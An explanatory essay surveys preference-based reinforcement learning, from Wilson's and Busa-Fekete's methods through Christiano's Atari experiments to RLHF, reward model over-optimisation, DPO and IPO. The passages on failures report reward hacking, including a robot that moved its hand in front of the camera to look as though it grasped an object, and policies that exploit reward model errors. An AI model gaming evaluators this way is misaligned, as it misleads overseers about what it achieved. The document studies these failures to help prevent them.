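When policies have many parameters, the method can't list them all, so Wilson and colleagues sample policies from the posterior, starting from a prior that favours small parameter values. They draw the sample using Hybrid Monte Carlo, a random search that follows the slope of the distribution towards more probable parameter settings. Evaluating a setting requires simulating what that policy would do from the start of each trajectory pair. The agent then uses the most probable policy in the sample.

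### Two ways to choose a question

Wilson and colleagues propose two rules for choosing what to ask. Under query by disagreement, the agent picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior and simulates both. If their trajectories are far enough apart on average, it shows the expert one trajectory from each policy. Otherwise, it tries another state and another pair of policies. The threshold is about 1.6σ, the distance at which an expert would answer correctly 95% of the time if one of the two policies were the target and were deterministic.

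Under the other rule, expected belief change, the agent evaluates a set of possible questions. For each one, it calculates how much each answer would change the posterior and weights the two changes by the probabilities of the answers. Suppose two policies are equally probable, and one predicts a given answer with probability 0.84 and the other with probability 0.16. Either answer from the expert would move the policies' probabilities from 50% each to 84% and 16%, a total change of 0.68. If both policies predicted the answer with the same probability, the expert's answer would not change the posterior. This rule takes about ten times as much computing time as query by disagreement.

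### Learning to balance and swing

Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with a random strategy, which ignores earlier answers and shows trajectories from two policies drawn from the prior. They simulated the expert with a program that had access to a hand-designed, near-optimal target policy.

| Task | Policy parameters | Steps in each trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | random questions found the target after only 25, so there was little to improve |
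| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12 | 10 or 20 (the paper gives both) | chosen questions were much better than random ones |
| Balancing a bicycle | 100 | 300 | chosen questions were only slightly better |

The method learned the target policy on all four tasks, even with random questions. On the mountain car and the pole, large regions of the parameter space produce almost identical behaviour, so the two trajectories in a random question were often hard for the expert to tell apart. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, which makes all policies look alike. The researchers therefore started every bicycle question from a nearly upright position, where bad policies are quickly recognizable and random questions work well.

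These are few questions for policies with up to 100 parameters. However, the simulated expert chose its answers using the same distance and kind of noise that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a target policy if its model of the expert is correct, but not how well it would work with people.

### Is the most similar behaviour the best?

People may well judge trajectories by something other than distance from the target policy. Suppose the target policy drives down a narrow street and passes close to a parked car. One trajectory runs 20 centimetres to the right of this path and scrapes the car. Another takes a parallel street and arrives safely. The first is closer to the target at almost every step, but any expert would prefer the second. The method would take that answer as evidence for policies that use the parallel street, or treat it as a mistake.

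The distance also depends on units. Adding a difference in position to a difference in steering angle requires deciding how many metres count as much as one degree, which is the kind of arbitrary choice that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Wirth and colleagues consider a meaningful distance hard to define in many domains, especially those with high-dimensional states.

### Breeding policies from the winners

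Busa-Fekete's method needs no distance and no target policy. It builds on work by Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2009), who used rewards to decide which policies should survive in an evolutionary search. Their algorithm, CMA-ES, keeps a normal distribution over the policy's parameters and repeats three steps:

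1. Draw several candidate policies from the distribution.
2. Run each one a number of times and rank the candidates.
3. Keep the best few, move the distribution towards them and adjust its spread.

In *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2013), Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues noticed that the third step uses only the order of the candidates. Rewards are needed only to produce that order, so they can be replaced if policies can be ranked by comparing their trajectories.

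The method uses the win probability, the chance that a trajectory from one policy is preferred to a trajectory from the other. One policy beats another if it wins more often than it loses. In their fuller 2014 account, Busa-Fekete and colleagues count an incomparable pair of trajectories as half a win for each policy, so winning more often than losing means having a win probability above one half.

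### Winning often and doing well on average

Ranking policies by win probability is a different goal from maximising expected utility. Suppose one policy always produces a trajectory with utility 1. Another has a 0.4 probability of producing a trajectory with utility 10, and otherwise produces one with utility 0. The first policy wins 60% of comparisons against the second, but the second has an expected utility of 4, compared with 1 for the first.

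Which policy is better depends on whether the utilities measure how much better one outcome is than another or only rank the outcomes. If the best outcome had a utility of 2 instead of 10, the order of the three outcomes would be the same and the first policy would still win 60% of the time. But the gamble's expected utility would fall to 0.8, below that of the first policy. Win probability depends only on the order of the outcomes, which is an advantage when only the order is known. It is a serious drawback when the size of the difference matters, as with the chemotherapy dose that wins nine comparisons out of ten and kills the patient in the tenth.

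These figures assume that the expert never makes a mistake. An expert who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers utility 1 to utility 0 only 73% of the time, but almost always prefers 10 to 1. The policy that always gives 1 then loses to the gamble, winning only about 44% of comparisons. Errors make the win probability depend partly on the size of the utility differences, but how much depends on how noisy the expert is. Two experts with the same tastes can therefore rank the same policies differently if one is more careful.

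### Three policies that beat one another

Win probability also doesn't always rank policies. Suppose each of three policies produces one of three trajectories with equal probability, and the expert always prefers the trajectory with higher utility.

| Policy | Utilities of its trajectories | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Q |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | R |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | P |

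Trajectories from P and Q can be paired in nine equally likely ways. P's 2 and 4 each beat only Q's 1, while P's 9 beats all three of Q's utilities, so P wins five times out of nine. Q beats R and R beats P by the same margin. This cycle comes from judging policies by how often they win, not from the expert's preferences over trajectories, which are perfectly consistent.

These three policies have equal expected utility, but the cycle doesn't depend on that. If P's best trajectory had a utility of 90 instead of 9, P's average would rise to 32, but P would still lose to R five times out of nine.

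To get a ranking anyway, Busa-Fekete and colleagues count how many other candidates each policy beats, called its Copeland score. They justify this with an idea from voting theory, the Smith set, which is the smallest group of candidates whose members each beat every candidate outside it. If three of seven candidates are in the Smith set, each of the three beats at least the four outsiders. An outsider can beat only other outsiders, so its score is at most three. Members of the Smith set therefore always rank above the other candidates.

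P, Q and R together form the Smith set, and they tie with a Copeland score of 1 each. The score also depends on which other candidates are present. If the search produces another policy that behaves just like Q, P beats two rivals while the others still beat only one each. P then moves into first place although none of the original three has changed. This could easily happen in an evolutionary search, which tends to produce similar candidates.

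A mixture can resolve the cycle. Suppose the agent picks P, Q or R at random before each run and follows that policy to the end. Counting ties as half a win, it beats P half the time when it has picked P, four times in nine when it has picked Q and five times in nine when it has picked R. This averages one half, and the same is true against Q and R. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that an unbeaten mixture always exists if small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the policies and their outcomes, and if the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. However, their search returns a single setting of the parameters rather than a mixture.

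### Stopping a comparison early

To avoid running obviously bad policies as often as good ones, the method holds a race in each generation. After each round of new trajectories, it estimates the win probability for every pair of policies, with a margin of error. It treats a pair as decided once the whole range of plausible values lies above or below one half. It drops a policy when enough rivals have already beaten more opponents than that policy still could, and accepts a policy when it has already beaten more opponents than enough of its rivals still could. The race continues among the pairs that could still affect the selection until all the places are filled or it reaches a limit.

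Busa-Fekete and colleagues first tested the race on random numbers, using it to find the five best of ten distributions. One version used the numbers themselves, and the other used only which of two numbers was higher. The version based on comparisons needed clearly fewer samples and was about as accurate or better in most cases. They attribute this to the statistical efficiency of counting wins over all pairs of samples. The range of possible values may also matter, because the margin of error for an average grows with it. A win rate always lies between 0 and 1, but they had to assume a wide range for some of the distributions.

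### Rewards against comparisons in cancer treatment

In 2013, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the cancer simulation for a more realistic test. Unlike Fürnkranz and colleagues, they tested policies trained on comparisons against policies trained on the original rewards, including the −60 for death. They gave each learning method 5,000 simulated courses of treatment, tested the resulting policy on 300 new patients, and repeated this 100 times. The training comparisons followed the same rule as before.

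| Method | Learns from | Deaths in the six-month simulation | Deaths in the twelve-month simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with comparisons | comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolutionary search with rewards | rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA(λ) | rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best fixed dose | – | 31.8% | 76.6% |
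| Random dose | – | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The two evolutionary searches are the most informative pair to compare, because they differ only in how they rank candidates. Over six months, the death rate was about a quarter lower with the version that used comparisons than with the version that used rewards. The researchers tuned the settings for the version with rewards and reused them for the version with comparisons, so the tuning can't explain the advantage. But over twelve months, the difference almost disappeared.

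The 2014 experiments used up to 10,000 simulated treatments. When most patients die, comparisons provide little information, because two fatal treatments are incomparable. With a death rate of 80%, both patients die in 64% of pairs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore added a version of the simulation with a higher survival rate. In this version, the two methods that learn from comparisons kept more patients alive than any other method, but their total reward was no better than that of a fixed or random dose. The researchers suggest that the reward did not express the real objective. That seems right if the objective is survival. However, the rule that produced the comparisons also put survival first, so measuring survival favors the methods trained on those comparisons.

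The search was easy in one respect, because the dose depended on only two parameters, one multiplying tumour size and the other toxicity. According to Wirth and colleagues, methods that search directly through policy parameters typically work with fewer than a hundred parameters.

### How many questions would a person have to answer?

A program made all the comparisons in these experiments, at almost no cost. With a person, the number of comparisons would be a serious obstacle. Hoeffding's inequality, which provides the race's margins of error, says that after n independent comparisons, the chance that the observed win rate differs from the true win probability by ε or more is at most

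2 × exp(−2nε²)

To tell a win probability of 60% from 50%, the margin has to be 0.1. For 95% confidence, the expression must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 185

The usual estimate from the standard error would give a margin of 0.1 after about 100 comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 because it guarantees the margin rather than approximating it. Even 185 may be too few in practice. If the true probability is 60%, the observed rate will be below 60% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. Halving the margin to 0.05 would make a clear result likely, but would take 738 comparisons.

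In the 2014 experiments, each generation had seven candidates, which form 21 pairs. At 185 comparisons per pair, ranking them all takes 3,885 comparisons, or more than four hours at four seconds each. Twenty generations would take about 86 hours. The race would save some of this time by dropping bad candidates early. However, candidates become harder to tell apart as the search approaches good policies.

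The published algorithm would need even more comparisons. To get as much as possible out of each simulation, it compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other. With 185 trajectories from each, that makes 34,225 comparisons for one pair of policies, but the inequality gives the same margin as for 185 separate comparisons because the trajectories are reused. This is sensible if simulation takes a lot of computation and a rule can make the comparisons instantly, but not if a person has to watch every pair.

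Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that each race does not need such high confidence, because the search can eliminate a wrongly chosen candidate in a later generation. Each policy in the 2014 experiments ran at most 100 times per generation. By the basic formula for the race, this gives a margin of about 0.23, so a policy would have had to win at least 73% of comparisons to be ranked above another with that confidence, yet the search still found good policies.

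Even with lower confidence, every new candidate needs fresh comparisons. Wilson's method can reuse old answers. Once the expert has compared two trajectories, the agent can calculate how well any policy fits that answer, including policies it has never shown to the expert. This works only because the method assumes that the expert judges trajectories by their distance from a target.

As another way to save the expert's time, Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggested training a model on the answers collected so far and letting it make some of the comparisons. The search would still rank and breed policies, but it would use the model's answers as well as the expert's.

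## Why did most methods come to learn a utility?

Busa-Fekete and colleagues only suggested that a trained model could make some of the comparisons in place of the expert. A method that learns a utility already has such a model, because it can predict the expert's answer by comparing two scores. This is one of three practical reasons, some stronger than others, why utilities became the usual choice.

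### Three practical advantages

If the van's planner finds fifty new routes, a utility function can score them all without asking the expert. Wirth and colleagues see this ability to generalise from earlier answers as an important step towards practical algorithms. Preference models and Wilson's method can also generalise from earlier answers, but a utility adds consistency. Its fifty scores always form a ranking, while a preference model's predictions for the 1,225 pairs of routes may contain cycles.

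A utility that scores single steps works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, so it also benefits from any improvement in them. I think this is the strongest of the three reasons, because the other approaches lacked this advantage. Preference models had no counterpart to the Bellman equation, and direct searches through policy parameters could handle only fairly small policies. However, most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a fixed reward, and the learned utility changes as answers come in. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps and had already worked with changing rewards.

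Finally, learning a utility separates questions, which take a person's time, from practice, which a simulator can run quickly. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later method that stores the agent's past experience and reuses it, rescoring it whenever new answers change the utility, although the rescoring takes a lot of computation. Separating questions from practice helps less on a real robot, where a trial may take more time and effort than an answer.

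### Five to forty answers on toy tasks

The experiments of the time did little to test these arguments. Wirth and colleagues report that typical state-of-the-art methods needed 5 to 40 comparisons to find an optimal policy on toy tasks such as the mountain car and the pendulum. A person could answer that many in minutes, but in nearly all of these experiments a program gave the answers by comparing the trajectories' total rewards. These answers therefore came from a hidden utility, which is what utility methods assume.

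The figure doesn't distinguish methods that learn a utility from those that don't, either. Wilson's direct method needed only 25 random questions on the acrobot, though its simulated expert judged trajectories by their similarity to a target policy rather than by their reward.

Such mismatches were common. Researchers changed the noise, the features or the available actions, so results from two papers on the same task usually couldn't be compared directly. Wirth and colleagues concluded that the field had no unified evaluation framework and that its algorithms could not yet be compared satisfactorily. A utility method and a preference model were both tested on the acrobot, but they also differed in how they improved the policy. Abdelkareem and colleagues say that researchers turned to utilities because learning a policy directly can be very inefficient, but they present this as a known drawback,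 not as the result of a controlled comparison.

The first common benchmark simulates experts who make mistakes. It compared two methods, but both learned a neural utility, so it couldn't show whether learning a preference relation or a policy would have worked better. Both methods worked well when the simulated expert made no errors and much worse when its answers became noisier.

### Learning Atari games from short clips

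The most influential evidence for learning a utility was a demonstration on much larger tasks. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks that may need thousands of hours of practice at one game, far more than a person could judge. They kept the usual steps of practice, questions and fitting, but ran them at the same time. While the agent practised, a person compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and a neural network learned a utility from the answers so far.

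The network scored each step of a clip, and training fitted the totals to the person's answers with the logistic loss. The researchers trained an ensemble of three such networks and averaged their scores after putting them on the same scale. To choose questions, they generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. If the networks gave the first clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred, that pair took priority over one for which all three gave 60%.

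They also removed clues about the goal from the environment. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the agent may learn without human help that falling matters. They therefore replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to discover. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black bar.

The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or just over 0.5% of the run. Such short clips let the researchers collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

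### How close did it come to the true reward?

The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, which their own agents never saw. They also ran it with simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Result with simulated answers |
|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | nearly as good as training on the true reward with 700 answers, and slightly better with 1,400 |
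| BeamRider and Pong | as good or nearly as good with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest and Qbert | eventually nearly as good, but slower |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | large improvement, but never as good |
| Enduro, a racing game | difficult to learn, as it was from the true reward |

An agent can do better with a learned utility than with the true reward because the utility may give it more guidance before it succeeds. If a certain movement usually comes before a success, the network may learn to give that movement a high score too.

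On most of the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On most Atari games, they worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Human answers worked better than simulated ones on Enduro, where people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. They also worked better on Ant, a walking robot, because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

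Those instructions make the human results harder to interpret. For a hopping robot, for example, contractors had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and use height to break near-ties. So the researchers had already specified the goal, in words instead of numbers. Each human result also came from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions on two of the robotics tasks.

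The method's real purpose was to teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. The hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 answers, given in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which produced a backflip that worked but was much less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. The Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from 1,300 answers, although changes in the background confused it.

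### Where the learned utility failed

When the researchers asked all their questions at the start, the agents often performed poorly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the goal from the early answers, and the agent pursued that part.

The Qbert agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Choosing questions by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. OpenAI also describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Adding thick lines to the picture fixed this by helping people judge depth. More answers of the same kind would not have fixed it, because people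 sincerely preferred the wrong behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced human interaction by a factor of about a thousand. For an Atari game, computing cost about $25, and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. That supports the case for separating questions from practice, but it doesn't show that doing so required a utility, because the researchers did not train a preference model or search directly for a policy on these tasks. They thought it unclear whether Wilson's method could handle complex tasks or real human answers, but did not test it.

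### From clips to text

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported a version that first imitated human players and then used comparisons to improve on them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a finished response is a trajectory. The learned utility is called a reward model.

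People saw four responses to a prompt and picked the best, so they didn't have to reread the prompt for every pair. With 5,000 of these choices, the model learned to continue stories in a positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. When the goal was vivid physical description, they preferred its continuations 86% of the time. Neither using 20,000 choices nor collecting choices during training clearly improved the results.

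Summarising was harder. Models trained on 60,000 answers mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Continuing to collect answers during training did help here. On one of the two sets of texts, people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one trained only on early answers. The answers were also noisy. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%.

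This work led to the standard pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses written by people. They then train a reward model on comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. These last two stages give two-stage RLHF its name. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. Liu and colleagues call InstructGPT (2022) a landmark of this approach.

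### The cost of leaving the starting model

In the second stage, the policy does not simply maximise the learned reward. It also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. For prompts x and responses y, the objective is to maximise

E_x [ E_{y∼π} r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here r is the reward model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If training has made a response ten times as likely and β is 0.1, its score falls by about 0.23. The reward model usually gives its score only at the end of the response, while the penalty applies token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. So the reinforcement learning algorithm must still determine which tokens contributed to the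 score.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their story task, it also helped define the goal, because they asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

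*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the formula "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". A smaller β allows a stronger tilt. A response that the reference policy would never give stays at probability zero, however high its reward.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Suppose a model can give three responses to a request for a summary. The reference policy gives a plain summary 60% of the time, a good one 39% of the time and a string of copied phrases 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the copied phrases a 5.

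| Policy | Chance of copied phrases | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Best policy with β = 2 | 6% | 1.71 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 25% | 2.47 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Best policy with β = 0.5 | 90% | 4.67 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

In over-optimisation of the reward model, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises a little and then collapses. A response on which the model is badly wrong does little harm while it is rare, but strong optimisation makes it common.

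*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This model supplied the comparisons for training a second reward model, called the proxy, and then scored the policies trained against the proxy. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, and then fell. Larger policies performed better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was very similar to that of smaller policies, and their gold reward peaked at about the same divergence.

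*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward model, and that some recent large-scale training succeeds without the penalty. One of its examples is reasoning training with rewards calculated by fixed rules. That training has no learned reward model to exploit, so it is weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward comes from comparisons.

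Another remedy is to lower scores that are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score of μ − σ²/(2β) for a response whose possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². With β = 1, copied phrases with a mean of 5 and a variance of 8 would score only 1. This works only if the estimated variance reflects the uncertainty, and an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake will show little variance.

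Developers can also update the reference policy during training. In a summarisation experiment with a gold reward, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better than a fixed β. Lowering β on a schedule helped too, but not as much.

How far the policy can safely move also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

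√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They derived this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution. It fitted their experiments closely, though the comparisons, up to 300,000 of them, came from a large reward model and not from people. If the formula holds, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%, and only if K can grow as well. The upper limit in their proof covers any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one trained without a reward model.

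## Does direct preference optimization learn a policy or a utility?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one way to train such a policy. It uses the same kind of comparisons and the same KL-penalised objective as two-stage RLHF, but skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. If the subtitle is right, DPO learns both a policy and a utility, so it is hard to place in the 2017 division.

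### From reward to policy and back

For a single prompt x, the objective gives a policy π the value

Σ_y π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

With its normalising term written out, the policy with the highest value is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, we can use this formula to rewrite the value of any policy π as

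β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π_r.

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

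r(x, y) = β ln(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

This expresses any reward function in terms of its own optimal policy. Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), and it cancels. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the difference is

d = β ln(π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

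The last step is to replace π_r with the policy being trained and minimise the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−d)), averaged over all the comparisons. Developers train a reward model with the same loss, except that d comes from a separate network's scores instead of the policy's probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so d is 0 for every comparison. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by 1 / (1 + e^d), the probability of ranking the two responses wrongly that is implied by the policy's current log-ratios. This weight is 0.5 when d = 0 and about 0.05 when d = 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

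### Two answers, worked both ways

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The better answer's true reward is 1 higher than the other's, so under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer it 73% of the time. Let β be 0.5.

With enough comparisons, a reward model learns the difference of 1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds started at 1 to 1, so they end at 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

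DPO reaches the same policy without estimating the rewards. If p is the policy's probability of giving the better answer, the reference probabilities cancel, and d = 0.5 × ln(p / (1 − p)). The average loss is lowest at d = 1, where the predicted preference rate matches the observed 73%. Then ln(p / (1 − p)) is 2, and p is again 0.88.

| Policy's probability of the better answer | Difference d | Average DPO loss |
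|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.582 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.602 |

The policy gives the better answer more often than people prefer it. With β = 1, both probabilities would be 0.73, and a smaller β makes the policy give the better answer more often.

### The utility inside the policy

The trained policy also defines a score for each answer, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. In the example, it is 0.5 × ln(0.881 / 0.5) = 0.28 for the better answer and 0.5 × ln(0.119 / 0.5) = −0.72 for the worse one. If the true rewards are 2 and 1, both implicit rewards are about 1.72 too low, but the difference of 1 between them is correct.

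It might seem that log-ratios could express only some utilities, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing important is lost. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so comparisons can't tell them apart and the agent doesn't need to. Within each group of equivalent functions, exactly one takes the form of a log-ratio. (The proof allows any policy at all, whereas a real network can represent only some.)

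DPO learns a policy, and the policy implies a utility. The 2017 division classifies methods by what the comparisons train. In DPO they train only the policy, so I would class it as direct policy learning. Liu and colleagues call it a one-stage method for the same reason. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as eliminating "explicit reward modeling", but an implicit reward remains. Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can use it to score a response that no person has judged, including one written by a different model.

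DPO's assumptions are closer to those of methods that learn a utility, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Like any utility, a policy's log-ratios can't fit preferences that form a cycle. Kaufmann and colleagues divide methods by whether they rely on a utility, and where DPO falls in that division depends on whether an implicit utility counts.

### Wilson's method and policy racing

Wilson's 2012 method also scores behaviour by its relation to a candidate policy. Both methods put the difference between two scores through an S-shaped function. Wilson's scores measure how close behaviour is to what the policy would do, while DPO's measure how much the policy has raised a response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's formula from the KL-penalised objective, not from Wilson's formula.

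Wilson's method and DPO can score the same trajectory differently. In the earlier example, the van that scraped a parked car scored well under Wilson's method because it stayed close to the target policy's path. Under DPO, a trajectory scores well only if the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy did, no matter how closely it resembles a good one. DPO also doesn't require anyone to decide how many metres of distance equal one degree of steering.

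Policy racing, the method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, has no score for a single trajectory. It counts how often one policy's trajectories beat another's.

| | Wilson's method | DPO | Policy racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one option | closeness to the candidate policy's behaviour | log-ratio to the reference policy | none |
| Assumption about the expert | has a target policy in mind | has a utility for every response | can compare trajectories |
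| Can old comparisons judge a new policy? | yes | yes | no |
| Can it fit a cycle of three options? | no | no | yes, because it fits no scores |

Like Wilson's method, DPO can reuse old comparisons only because it assumes something about what lies behind the expert's answers.

### When everyone agrees

In the two-answer example, reward modelling and DPO ended at the same policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two objectives have the same optimal policy even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the proof requires the best-fitting rewards to be finite, which they aren't when one answer wins every comparison.

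In that case the logistic loss has no minimum, since a larger d always lowers it further. DPO can increase d only by changing the policy, so it keeps raising the winning answer's log-ratio relative to the losing answer's. If training continues long enough, the losing answer's probability falls towards zero, whatever the value of β.

The people who judge a pair of answers can all agree even when the wider population is divided. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent judgements will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If only one person judges each pair, as is normal in a large dataset of long responses, every pair looks unanimous.

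Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in theory, because a reward model trained on unanimous comparisons should also increase the difference between its scores without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice, because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the data perfectly. Suppose its training stops when the difference, d, is 3. The best policy then gives the preferred answer with probability 0.998 if β = 0.5, but only 0.65 if β = 5, so the penalty still works. DPO would give the same policies if its training stopped at d = 3. But DPO fits the comparisons by moving the policy, so developers can't limit one without limiting the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to reduce the problem.

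### A bounded target

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to DPO's objective. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of being preferred adds 2.3 to the log-odds, nearly six times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

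Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself. It maximises the policy's win probability against the policy μ that produced the compared answers, minus a KL penalty with strength τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ μ) / τ)

Here P(y ≻ μ) is the chance that people prefer y to an answer drawn from μ. This chance can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. Like DPO, IPO scores each answer, but the score is a win rate against answers drawn from μ and can change if μ changes.

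To train a policy this way, IPO needs a loss that uses only recorded comparisons. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus the log-ratio of the rejected one, which is d without the factor β. The loss for each comparison is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

DPO has no target for the gap between the two log-ratios, while IPO has a target of 1/(2τ) and penalises gaps above or below it. The table shows the probability that the best policy assigns to the better of two answers when the reference policy assigns 0.5 to each.

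| Comparisons won by the better answer | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, τ = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

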